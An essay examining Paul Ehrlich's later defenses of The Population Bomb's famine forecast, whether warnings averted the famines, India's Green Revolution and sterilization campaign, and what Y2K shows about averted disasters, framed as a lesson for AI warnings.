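# Paul Ehrlich's later defenses of The Population Bomb, and whether AI warnings can use the same argument

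## What did Ehrlich predict, and how did he defend it later?

Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) was a Stanford University biologist who made his scientific reputation studying butterflies and became known to the public for *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968 as a 95-cent paperback. His wife Anne, also a biologist, wrote it with him, but only his name appeared on the cover. The book sold three million copies. The Ehrlichs argued that the world was adding people faster than it could grow food, and predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale never happened.

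The Ehrlichs defended the book in a sequel, *The Population Explosion* (1990), in a 2009 essay, and in interviews for the rest of Paul Ehrlich's life. Some of their defenders later argued that the predicted famines did not happen because people had listened to warnings like his. Anyone who warns of a disaster may want to use that argument if the disaster doesn't happen, including the people who now warn of disaster from AI. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026), and writers were still arguing about his record that December.

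### The forecast of 1968

Ehrlich began the Prologue of *The Population Bomb* with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that the world would undergo famines in the 1970s and that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." He wrote that it was already so late that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate." In later editions, he changed the date of the famines to the 1970s and 1980s.

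Ehrlich based this prediction on how quickly populations double. A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. Ehrlich estimated that the world's population had once taken a thousand years to double, then 200, then 80, and by 1968 about 37. In poorer countries, it took 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, power supply and doctors in that time just to keep living standards from falling. Ehrlich thought this would be very hard even for the United States, and he expected countries without industry to fail. He wrote that food production in those countries was falling further behind population growth every year, and that the "logical conclusion" was mass starvation. He thought the next nine years would "probably tell the story."

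On the same page, Ehrlich conceded that programs to grow more food could save many lives, but said they would bring only "a stay of execution" unless governments also controlled population growth. The Prologue therefore mixes unconditional forecasts, which describe what will happen whatever anyone does, with conditional warnings, which describe what will happen unless people take some stated action. Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s and a rise in the death rate unconditionally. His longer-range claim, that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" if birth rates did not come down, was a conditional warning. David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, the conservation group behind the book, gave only a conditional warning in his Foreword, where he hoped for "a chance to exert control in time."

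In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, "What If I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich presented population control as a wager. If he was right, it would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed and better housed. This argument holds only if the remedies do little harm, and his critics later disputed that they did.

### Death rates and food after 1968

The claim about the death rate is the easiest part of the forecast to check because it implies a number. "Hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million. Over ten years, in a world of about four billion people, that is 20 million extra deaths a year, or 5 per 1,000 people. The world death rate at the time was about 13 per 1,000, so it should have risen to about 18 if the forecast was right.

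The world's annual death rate fell to about 10 per 1,000 people by the late 1980s, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*. In the decades after the book, world population more than doubled and calories per person rose by 24 percent. Famines did strike Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and other places in the 1970s. Joe Hasell and Max Roser, who tally famines for Our World in Data, put the decade's famine deaths in the low millions, 1 or 2 percent of what Ehrlich had forecast.

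In 2010 the United Nations still counted 925 million hungry people in a world of nearly seven billion. But Ehrlich had forecast famine, not chronic hunger, which weakens people over years and leaves children vulnerable to disease. There is little room to argue that the Prologue's unconditional prediction was right, because the death rate fell instead of rising.

### Predictions that change what they predict

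A self-negating (or self-defeating) prophecy is a prediction that fails because people hear it and act to prevent what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described the mechanism in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. A public prediction about society becomes a new element in the situation, so it can change the course of events. A forecast of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on the comet's orbit. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and the masses would sink into misery. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organized partly in response, and their unions slowed the process Marx had foreseen.

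Merton explained how a prediction can fail, but his account does not excuse every failed prediction. A defender who uses it has to show that people heard the forecast, acted because of it, and changed the outcome by doing so. Ehrlich's defenders face a further difficulty because he wrote that the famines would come in spite of any crash programs. If crash programs then prevented them, the warning may have been useful, but the forecast was still wrong. It was wrong about whether action could prevent the famines, which is what would make it self-negating. The conditional warning is much easier to defend using Merton's account.

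### The claim that the disaster had come

In their 1990 book *The Population Explosion*, the Ehrlichs wrote that the fuse had been burning in 1968 and that the bomb had now "detonated." By their count, at least 200 million people, most of them children, had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968, despite crash programs to grow more food. Wikipedia's biography, *Paul R. Ehrlich*, summarizes the argument as a claim that the catastrophe predicted in *The Population Bomb* "had in fact come to pass."

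The Ehrlichs argued that the disaster had already happened, so they could not credit warnings with preventing it. They mentioned the crash programs only to say that people had died in spite of them. The rest of *The Population Explosion* (1990) is a new warning, which the Publishers Weekly reviewer thought readers should not ignore. The reviewer described the Ehrlichs going country by country through exhausted soils and groundwater, global warming and dwindling biodiversity, then explaining how ordinary people could support a planned reduction in population.

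The count of 200 million falls within "hundreds of millions," but it doesn't measure what Ehrlich forecast. It covers 22 years, where the first edition had allowed ten, and it includes deaths from disease among the badly nourished, which were already happening on a large scale before the book came out. Ehrlich himself had put deaths from starvation in 1968 at 3.5 million or more and called this "a mere handful" beside the numbers to come within a decade or so, so he was forecasting a surge far above the existing toll. Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made the same distinction in *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000). He granted that hundreds of millions of people were malnourished, but denied that the world had seen mass starvation, and he blamed war and political instability for famines such as those in Ethiopia and Somalia.

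Ehrlich's later statements also weakened the death count as evidence for the book. Introducing a 2018 interview with him, the public-affairs program Climate One summarized his view as being that there is enough to go around but it does not reach everyone. Ehrlich himself said that many people consume too much and several billion consume too little. That may well be right, but if there is enough food and the poor cannot get it, their deaths do not show that population outran the food supply, which was the book's thesis in 1968.

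### The defenses of 2009

*The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), an essay in a journal of sustainable development, is the fullest defense of the book. The essay is more candid than its critics tend to acknowledge.

The Ehrlichs later distinguished the predictions in the 1968 book from its scenarios. The scenarios are invented histories of the years ahead, including plagues and wars, and critics have often quoted them as failed predictions. The Ehrlichs replied that they had told readers at the time that none would come true exactly as written. They also called the scenarios a tactical error and conceded that the timing was far off. Their reply is a fair defense of the scenarios, but it doesn't apply to the Prologue, which plainly predicts famines in the coming decade.

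The Ehrlichs gave two answers about the famines themselves. One repeated their hunger count, now perhaps 300 million deaths since 1968. Their 1990 count was at least 200 million, or about 9 million a year over the first 22 years. The new total adds 100 million over the next 19 years, or a little over 5 million a year. Both totals are loose, so the yearly rates are too, but taken at face value they weaken the Ehrlichs' defense, because deaths from hunger were falling while the population grew.

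In their other answer, the Ehrlichs admitted that the famines had been smaller than the agricultural literature of the 1960s had led them to expect. They attributed this mainly to the Green Revolution, the spread from the 1960s of high-yield wheat and rice, with fertilizer and irrigation, in poorer countries. It had raised harvests faster than many agricultural experts then thought likely, and the Ehrlichs had trusted those experts. This admission is probably the best part of the essay, because it identifies an error and its cause. It explains why two biologists would have believed that famine was coming, but not why they wrote in the Prologue that nothing could prevent it, which is a much stronger claim than "experts doubt that yields can rise fast enough."

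They answered the charge of alarmism by writing that the book's worst flaw was being "much too optimistic." In 1968 they had not grasped how serious climate disruption would be, and they now thought it likely to be catastrophic. Even if they were right about climate change, it is a separate hazard with separate evidence, so underestimating it does not make up for overestimating the risk of famine.

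The Ehrlichs also defended the book by pointing to the good it had done. They counted lower birthrates as a goal that the world had partly achieved. They said the book had alerted people to environmental problems and brought human numbers into the debate about the future, as they had hoped. In their abstract, they wrote that "there has been no controversy" about its importance in drawing attention to population. They have a strong case that it drew attention. In Retro Report's *Population Bomb*, a short 2015 documentary made with the New York Times, Ehrlich said that he had been on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* perhaps twenty times, and that Zero Population Growth, the organization he had helped to found, grew from 600 members to 60,000. At 85, in an interview that Air & Space published in *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he said the book's main contribution was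 to make population control "acceptable" as a subject for debate.

Attention is only the first step in Merton's mechanism, and the Ehrlichs hardly went beyond it. In their 2009 essay, they raised the self-negating claim only as a question about how much the book had contributed to the fall in the American birthrate, and they did not claim to know the answer. Even a large effect would do little to defend the forecast, because the famines were supposed to strike poorer countries, and Americans having two children instead of three did not feed people in Bengal. People who say that *The Population Bomb* prevented the famines are making a stronger claim than the Ehrlichs did.

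### A disaster that came, was averted and is still on its way

By 2009, the Ehrlichs had said that the disaster had happened, that better harvests had made it smaller than they expected, and that it lay ahead. These claims can all be true only if "the disaster" changes its meaning. Chronic hunger had happened. The new wheat and rice had held off the great famine predicted for the 1970s. The disaster still ahead was a general collapse, caused as much by climate disruption and worn-out land as by a shortage of food.

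The phrase "a stay of execution" suggests how the Ehrlichs could reconcile their claims. A population can exceed what the land can sustain for a long time by using up soil and groundwater faster than nature replaces them. Meanwhile, harvests rise, death rates fall and the critics look right. Ehrlich made roughly this case late in life, in an interview that Population Balance titled *Sawing off the Limb on Which We are Perched*. He said that people who called the book a dud "don't know what they're talking about," and cited the economist Partha Dasgupta's estimate that the Earth could sustainably support about three billion people, or perhaps three and a half billion at a Mexican standard of living. The argument is serious, and the conditional half of the Prologue does anticipate it, but its weakness is that no number of good decades can count as evidence against it.

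Ehrlich sometimes gave a date. In a CBS clip that Retro Report labels January 1979, he said the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years," by which he meant "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity." When the filmmakers raised his record with him decades later, he answered that predictions do not necessarily come true and that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. Stewart Brand, a former student of Ehrlich's who later founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had believed the forecast so fully that he organized sixty people to starve in public. In the same film, he asked how many years must pass without the world ending before one decides that "that reason was wrong." Ehrlich did not give a number in the film. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), from the NESS, a skeptics' society, reported that he was then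 calling the collapse of civilization a "near certainty" within decades. The article reasonably notes that Ehrlich's past errors do not make him wrong now, but they are a reason to check whether he is still working from the same premises.

In the film, Ehrlich also conceded that he had written things he would not write today, and explained that he had sounded more certain because he "was trying to bring people to get something done." He seems to have meant this as a defense, and it does suggest that he intended the Prologue as a warning even though he phrased it as a forecast. But a reader in 1968 could not tell how much of his certainty came from evidence and how much was meant to persuade. In the same interview, he denied that his language had been too apocalyptic and said it would be "even more apocalyptic today."

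Ehrlich was sometimes less rigid, but he conceded little more than changes of emphasis. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* reports a late conversation in which he said that he would now emphasize parts of the book differently, and that a scientist who believes exactly what he believed fifty years ago must be in a dull field. His appearance on *60 Minutes* to discuss the loss of wildlife drew enough ridicule that Noahpinion addressed it in *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, an essay that still urges people to keep listening to environmental warnings. Ehrlich replied on Twitter that he had made some mistakes, but no basic ones.

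### The dispute after his death

The obituaries of March 2026 mostly combined praise with criticism. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) described a scientific crusader whom people honored for his prophetic warnings and harshly criticized when the worst of them did not come true. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) credited him with alerting the public to the possible problems of overpopulation, but said he had influenced oppressive policies by stressing population growth above everything else.

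The argument resumed on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal, published a retrospective that called Ehrlich a "visionary." Dmitri Bolt objected on the conservative site Townhall on 1 December, under the headline *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026). Two days later the journalist Jerusalem Demsas attacked the retrospective at greater length in the magazine The Argument.

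In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) complained mainly about what the tribute left out. Someone who read only the tribute, she wrote, would take Ehrlich for a butterfly researcher whose interest in population dynamics happened to extend to humans. It gave one paragraph to the book that made him famous, noting that critics disliked its tone and its "failed predictions" (quotation marks in the original). It omitted the coercion he had recommended, although India went on to sterilize more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977. Her headline is too broad, since a wrong forecast about famine doesn't discredit his work on butterflies. Death rates support her criticism of the forecast itself, though she credited Ehrlich with making it specific enough to be shown wrong.

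Demsas also compared Ehrlich with other scientists whom PNAS has honored in the same series. Stephen Hawking predicted in 1971 what would happen when two black holes merge, and in 2025 physicists observed a merger that confirmed it. A defender of Ehrlich could reply, following Merton, that governments can react to forecasts, unlike black holes, so a failed prediction about society needs a different kind of check from one in physics. According to Demsas, the tribute does not make this argument and only puts the failure in quotation marks before moving on.

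## Did the warnings avert the famines?

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, argued that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, he therefore called it "the height of injustice" to deride the alarmists later because "it did not turn out so bad after all." In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he wrote that when a mistake could be catastrophic, people should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one.

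Carl Haub, a demographer at the Population Reference Bureau in Washington, reportedly said it made no sense to criticize Ehrlich as an alarmist, because countries had acted on warnings from him and others. In the secondhand version of the remark, he names no country or program, so his claim needs checking against what governments and funders actually did.

The strongest version of the defense is that the warnings helped prevent the famine they predicted. In the mid-1960s India relied on imported grain, its population was growing by more than 2 percent a year, and many agricultural experts expected worse. The argument is that frightened governments and foundations then paid for better seed, fertilizer and contraception, and the great famine did not come. On this view, a critic who now cites full granaries as proof that the alarm was foolish is treating the warning's success as evidence against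 it.

Jonas was right that a missing disaster does not by itself discredit a warning. But it does not vindicate one either, since no disaster follows a false alarm. To claim that a warning averted a disaster, and that this excuses the failed forecast, a defender has to show four things:

- The hazard was real. If a hurricane was always going to turn out to sea, evacuating the town saved nobody.
- The response removed the hazard. People may act on a warning while something unrelated ends the danger.
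- The warning caused the response. The people who solved the problem may have started work before the warning, or for other reasons.
- The forecast allowed for a response. A forecaster who said that nothing could help was wrong about that if help arrived, however many lives the warning saved.

### Food

The hazard was real, although probably smaller than Ehrlich thought. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and in 1966 the country imported about 10 million tons of grain, mostly from the United States. That is enough to feed roughly 60 million people for a year at 170 kilograms each.

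The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Science* in 2003 that if poorer countries had received no new crop varieties after 1965, people there would have had 13 to 14 percent fewer calories each by 2000, and 32 to 42 million more young children would have been malnourished. An average shortfall of that size would have made a failed monsoon much more dangerous, but it is much less severe than the famines Ehrlich predicted, which would have killed hundreds of millions of people by 1980.

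Their estimate also supports the claim that the response removed much of the hazard. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. But better seed could not prevent every famine. Charles Mann, in Smithsonian magazine, cited the economist Stephen Devereux's count of four to five million famine deaths in the 1970s, most of them due to war.

*The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968, too late to have caused this response. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began their wheat program in 1943, and Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who later led it, joined the next year. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960, and its breeders released IR8, the first widely grown high-yield rice, in November 1966. That year India bought 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed. In March 1968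 William Gaud, who ran the US foreign aid agency, named the effort the Green Revolution. When the book came out two months later, Indian farmers were harvesting a wheat crop about a third larger than their previous record.

No major newspaper reviewed the book for four months after it was published, according to Smithsonian magazine, and it reached the best-seller lists only after Ehrlich appeared on the *Tonight Show* in February 1970. By then the new wheat had been spreading in India for several seasons.

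The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* gives most of the credit to the Indian state, which began expanding agricultural research in the 1950s, before *The Population Bomb* was published. The state also subsidized fertilizer and irrigation, guaranteed farmers a minimum price and built up public stocks of grain. The public stocks and subsidized rations mattered as well as the seed, because plentiful grain does not help people who cannot buy it.

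A defender could still argue that the warnings helped after 1970. In 1971 the World Bank and other donors created a permanent international network to fund crop research, and the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, worried openly about population. Public alarm may have made that money easier to raise. But it would be hard to show that Ehrlich's book contributed much, since McNamara and the foundations had many other sources for the same worry.

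### Earlier warnings

The argument that warnings helped avert famine is stronger for those published before Ehrlich's. In 1948 the ecologist William Vogt published *Road to Survival* and the conservationist Fairfield Osborn published *Our Plundered Planet*. Both warned that people were exhausting the land that fed them. Even these books came five years after the Mexican wheat program began, but they were part of a wider worry that did reach funders. In 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural advisers urged it to take on the world food problem, arguing that population growth and hunger made poor countries unstable and open to communism. The foundation extended its crop work to India later in the decade. The historian John Perkins has argued that this link between population, hunger and security was a main reason governments and foundations paid for the new varieties.

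A clearer example came in 1959, when a team sponsored by the Ford Foundation warned the Indian government that the country would be 28 million tons short of grain by 1965–66 if harvests kept growing at their existing rate. The team recommended concentrating fertilizer, seed, credit and advice in the most promising districts, and India began a program on those lines in 1960. The size of the predicted gap was questionable and the program's early results were mixed, but the warning was conditional and included a remedy, and the government acted on it.

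Two warnings from 1967 came too late to affect the first purchases of seed. William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired diplomat, wrote in *Famine 1975!* that famine was now inevitable. In *The World Food Problem*, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers called for an unprecedented effort to raise food production, and for population programs that would start immediately but have most of their effect after 1985. Johnson had already been worried about food for some time. During the Indian drought, he released American grain a little at a time to push India's government into spending more on farming. India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, already wanted the new wheat and used the crisis to overcome opponents at home.

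Warnings probably did help to avert serious hunger, if "warnings" means two decades of reports, foundation memoranda and diplomatic pressure. Noahpinion argues that scientists such as Borlaug did not need Ehrlich to tell them that feeding a growing population would be hard, but did need to be worried enough to spend their careers on it. That is a reason to value alarm in general, but it gives little credit to The Population Bomb, which was published after the breeders had done the work.

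Borlaug shared some of Ehrlich's fears. In his Nobel lecture of December 1970, he said the Green Revolution had won only "a temporary success" against hunger, which would not last unless people also curbed population growth. Kovarik presents this as agreement with Ehrlich, and the two men did agree about the long-range danger. But Borlaug also said that the new methods, if fully used, could provide enough food for the next three decades, whereas Ehrlich had said that the battle to feed humanity was already lost.

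### Births

The other possible response was to have fewer children. Births matter less than harvests for a forecast about the 1970s, because a lower birthrate is slow to change how much food a country needs. Suppose a country with 40 births a year per 1,000 people had cut them by 15 percent, or 6 per 1,000, at the start of 1969. After five years its population would have been at most about 3 percent smaller, and the missing people would all have been small children, who eat less than adults. India's wheat harvest rose by more than 60 percent over a similar period. Even a very effective birth control campaign could not have prevented a famine due in the 1970s, though it might have made one less likely in the 1990s.

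The Ehrlichs themselves raised the possibility that the book affected American births, and yearly figures allow a rough check. The table gives the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birthrates. The figures come from US vital statistics and are rounded to one decimal place.

| Year | Rate | Year | Rate | Year | Rate | Year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
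| 1957 | 3.8 | 1962 | 3.5 | 1967 | 2.6 | 1972 | 2.0 |
| 1958 | 3.7 | 1963 | 3.3 | 1968 | 2.5 | 1973 | 1.9 |
| 1959 | 3.7 | 1964 | 3.2 | 1969 | 2.5 | 1974 | 1.8 |
| 1960 | 3.7 | 1965 | 2.9 | 1970 | 2.5 | 1975 | 1.8 |
| 1961 | 3.6 | 1966 | 2.7 | 1971 | 2.3 | 1976 | 1.7 |

More than 60 percent of the fall in the US fertility rate between 1957 and 1976 had happened by 1968. The rate then stayed level for two years and dropped again after 1970, just as Ehrlich became famous, so he may have had some influence. But in the same few years several states legalized abortion, the Supreme Court extended the right to the whole country, Congress began paying for family planning clinics, and more women took jobs. West Germany's rate also fell, from about 2.5 in the mid-1960s to below 1.5 a decade later, and Ehrlich's television appearances probably don't explain that. He may have persuaded some couples,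 but we can't distinguish them from everyone else in these figures.

World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Some estimates put the peak in 1963 and others in 1968, so it came before the book had many readers. UnHerd (2026) attributes the earlier turn in birthrates to prosperity, urbanization and girls' education. Governments had also begun to act. India started its national family planning program in 1952, 16 years before the book. Ehrlich himself did not think the warnings had succeeded. Deseret News (2026) recounts that on the *Tonight Show* in 1980 he said the population was "still growing like a skyrocket," though he mentioned the lower American birthrate as a small encouraging sign.

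Earlier alarm about population may still have slowed its growth somewhat by helping to raise money for contraception. How much depends on whether family planning programs lower fertility or merely serve couples who have already decided to have fewer children. The best evidence comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. In 1977 researchers divided about 140 villages into two groups. In one, health workers visited married women at home every two weeks and offered them a choice of contraceptives. The other had only the ordinary government service. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that fertility in the visited villages was about 15 percent lower by 1982, and that the gap lasted until 1996. Fertility also fell substantially in the comparison villages.

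Lant Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, argued in 1994 that family planning programs make little difference to fertility. He found that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences between countries in how many they had. He objected that Matlab had spent far more per woman than a normal national program could afford. John Bongaarts, a demographer at the Population Council, replied that many births in poorer countries were unwanted, and that programs could prevent them and make small families more acceptable. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that programs lowered fertility in poorer countries by about 1.2 births per woman in the early 1980s.

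Matlab supports Bongaarts's view that a program can work, and Pritchett's view that most of the decline has other causes. A reasonable reading is that programs sped up a decline that would mostly have happened without them. Concern about population did sometimes lead to these programs. Noahpinion gives the example of Iran, whose religious leaders introduced an effective and voluntary program in the 1990s because they were worried about food.

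Ehrlich can take only limited credit for such programs, because he thought they were inadequate. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation, quotes him saying that "well-spaced children" would starve just as surely as unplanned ones. Hoff concludes that the book made room for radical views on population, but that its impact was fleeting and it may even have harmed the movement.

### What the Prologue allowed

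The Prologue also largely fails the requirement that the forecast leave room for a response. Ehrlich conceded that food programs could save many lives, but he predicted hundreds of millions of deaths even with them. Devereux's higher figure of five million is a fortieth of 200 million, the smallest total that fits Ehrlich's prediction. The new wheat and rice may have saved enough lives to explain some of the difference, but if so, Ehrlich had greatly underestimated what such programs could do.

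In the first edition, Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He removed the sentence from the 1971 edition, after India's harvests had improved. In *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* (Publishers Weekly, 2008), he admitted that advances such as the Green Revolution had been "more successful than we expected," and he admitted it again in the 2009 essay.

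### The cost of listening

Acting on a warning can also do harm. One of Ehrlich's proposals could have helped bring about the famine he predicted. The Paddocks had recommended "triage," a practice from battlefield medicine in which doctors leave the hopeless cases and treat those they can save. They proposed that the United States send food only to countries that might eventually feed themselves, and give up on others, including India. Ehrlich had called emergency food aid to India hopeless in 1967, and in *The Population Bomb* he wrote that there was "no rational choice" except some form of the Paddocks' plan. The United States did not adopt it. If it had cut India off during the drought, India would have lost enough grain to feed some 60 million people, and the resulting famine would have looked like proof that the Paddocks and Ehrlich were right.

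India did carry out a sterilization campaign. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended democratic government, and her son Sanjay took up population control. Many states made sterilization a condition for ration cards, water, electricity or medical care, and officials had quotas to fill. The official count is about 8.3 million operations from April 1976 to March 1977, though published totals differ, partly because writers use different dates. A government inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the campaign.

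There is some evidence that Ehrlich contributed to forced sterilization in India. The development economist Gita Sen told Retro Report that his book's message appealed to India's elites, who preferred to think that the poor were poor because they had too many children. Western institutions shared this outlook. Columbia Magazine's *Can We Talk About Overpopulation* describes Western family planners, eager to slow population growth, supporting forced sterilization in Asia, and McNamara praised India for finally dealing with its "population problem." Ehrlich had openly recommended what he called "coercion in a good cause." When an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed sterilizing every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors.

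That passage is also evidence against blaming Ehrlich much, because it shows that an Indian minister made the proposal before Ehrlich published his book. India had run a family planning program since 1952 and was already paying people to be sterilized in the 1960s. The Breakthrough Institute blames the climate of fear around the book, and names Douglas Ensminger, the Ford Foundation's representative in India, as someone who built population control into the Indian state. But Ensminger worked there from 1951 to 1970, so most of his work came before the book had any influence. Ehrlich denied responsibility for the abuses, and Smithsonian magazine notes that he had not advocated the programs' brutality and discrimination. His book probably made coercion more respectable among people who already favored it, but nothing in this evidence suggests that Sanjay Gandhi needed the book.

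Ehrlich's defenders have to apply the same standard to the good and bad results. If they credit him with smaller families because he added to a general climate of alarm, they must also give him a share of the blame for the sterilizations. If they argue that India would have sterilized those people anyway, they must also accept that it would have bought the wheat without him, since the dates for the wheat are much clearer.

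The campaign also seems to have achieved very little. Noahpinion finds no visible change in the slow decline of Indian fertility, and the population grew by about 24 percent between the 1971 and 1981 censuses. Voters removed Indira Gandhi from office in March 1977, partly out of anger at the sterilizations. The following year, the number of operations fell below one million, as people avoided even the voluntary services.

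## What do Y2K and the ozone layer show about averted disasters?

Ehrlich's book came too late to have averted the famines, but two other cases show what happens to a warning's reputation when people act on it in time. Programmers warned that computers would fail when the year 2000 began (the "Y2K" problem), and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to stop producing them.

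People who work to prevent disasters often complain of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation looks unnecessary because it prevented the harm. But no harm occurs after a false alarm either, so we need evidence of what would have happened without the preparation to tell the two apart.

### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, and the practice became standard even as memory got cheaper. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99 to get 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. The program might then keep running anyway, fill a database with errors or stop working, and it was nearly impossible to predict which, according to *New Initials, Old Issues*, an essay by the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) on what Y2K can teach people about AI.

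Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, published the first known warning about the Y2K problem in 1971, when he wrote that two-digit years called for "extreme caution." In 1979 he wrote that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000." Congress held its first hearing on the problem in 1996, and President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs in February 1998.

Programmers had to search old code for dates, correct them and test the result. Many organizations budgeted about a dollar per line of code. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, but none is reliable.

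### What went wrong in January 2000

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, has the fullest official list of failures. Hundreds of faults came to light, and none caused serious disruption. Medicare made $50 million in payments one day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Seven nuclear power plants had minor glitches in systems unrelated to safety, and a US military intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station. Abroad, dialysis machines failed in Egypt, a court in Bari lost its 1999 records, and 8,900 people in the Russian Far East lost their heating. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K had caused each one. Repairs caused some of the faults. For example, an update garbled the government listings in Milwaukee's phone book.

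The list is probably far from complete, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Britain, Germany and 30 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. They could have kept a broken payroll system quiet, but they could not have hidden a failure as large as a national blackout.

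The most frightening predictions were about embedded chips, the small processors built into elevators, pipelines and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The earlier estimate was wrong, since repairs can't explain much of the drop: engineers could rarely fix such chips without scrapping the equipment around them.

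### Was the money wasted?

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was justified, but it had spent two years urging people to do the work. The best-known skeptic is the Australian economist John Quiggin, who had mocked the scare in newspaper columns before January 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argued that most of the money was wasted and that most organizations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

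Quiggin's main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that November a British business group advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Little went wrong in those countries. Surveys had also found many small American businesses unprepared, but few of them reported failures. Quiggin added that the consulting firm Gartner had expected 35 percent of all failures to occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system failed that year, so he argued that by the middle of 1999 people had good reason to expect few problems in January.

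Defenders of the repairs have three replies. One is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepted that this might be true of very poor countries, but called it "absurd" for Italy. He also pointed out that countries still running old machines and code should have had the most trouble.

Another reply is that these countries benefited from work done elsewhere. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that late starters had used tools and lessons from the countries that went first, that multinational companies had fixed their foreign plants, and that outsiders had underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999. Quiggin asked why Australia had not done what Italy did. That is a fair question about Australia, but not every country could have waited for another to write the tools.

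Finally, defenders say that staff on standby fixed faults quickly or switched to manual systems. This explains the calm, but it also supports Quiggin, because it means that many organizations could safely have waited. The president's Y2K council reported that over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K glitches before January 2000, almost all of them unnoticed by the public. This supports Quiggin too, because it means the fault was common and usually easy to fix.

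Some Y2K repairs could not safely wait. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin predicted that the argument would never be resolved, and several programmers disagreed with him in the comments. One who had worked on laboratory software said his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil, so a laboratory that stops for a few days can't catch up later. Quiggin replied that for programmers in large organizations with date-critical systems, "Y2K was a big deal and the remediation effort was a success." He objected to applying the same standard to everyone else, which included checking the microwave ovens at the agency where he sat on the board.

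### What calm can tell us

A small calculation shows why both sides argue about Italy rather than the United States. Suppose there is an even chance that a hazard is real. A real hazard causes a disaster with probability 0.8 if people ignore it and 0.1 if they address it. A hazard that isn't real never causes one. The table shows the average results for 1,000 such warnings, 500 of which are about real hazards.

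| | Calm, hazard real | Calm, hazard not real | All calm outcomes | Chance the hazard was real, given calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People address it | 450 | 500 | 950 | 450/950 = 47% |
| People ignore it | 100 | 500 | 600 | 100/600 = 17% |

If people respond to a warning and no disaster follows, the chance that the hazard was real falls only from 50 to 47 percent. It would be a mistake to either ridicule or congratulate the person who gave the warning on that evidence. If people do nothing and no disaster follows, the chance falls from 50 to 17 percent, so cases where people didn't prepare provide most of the information.

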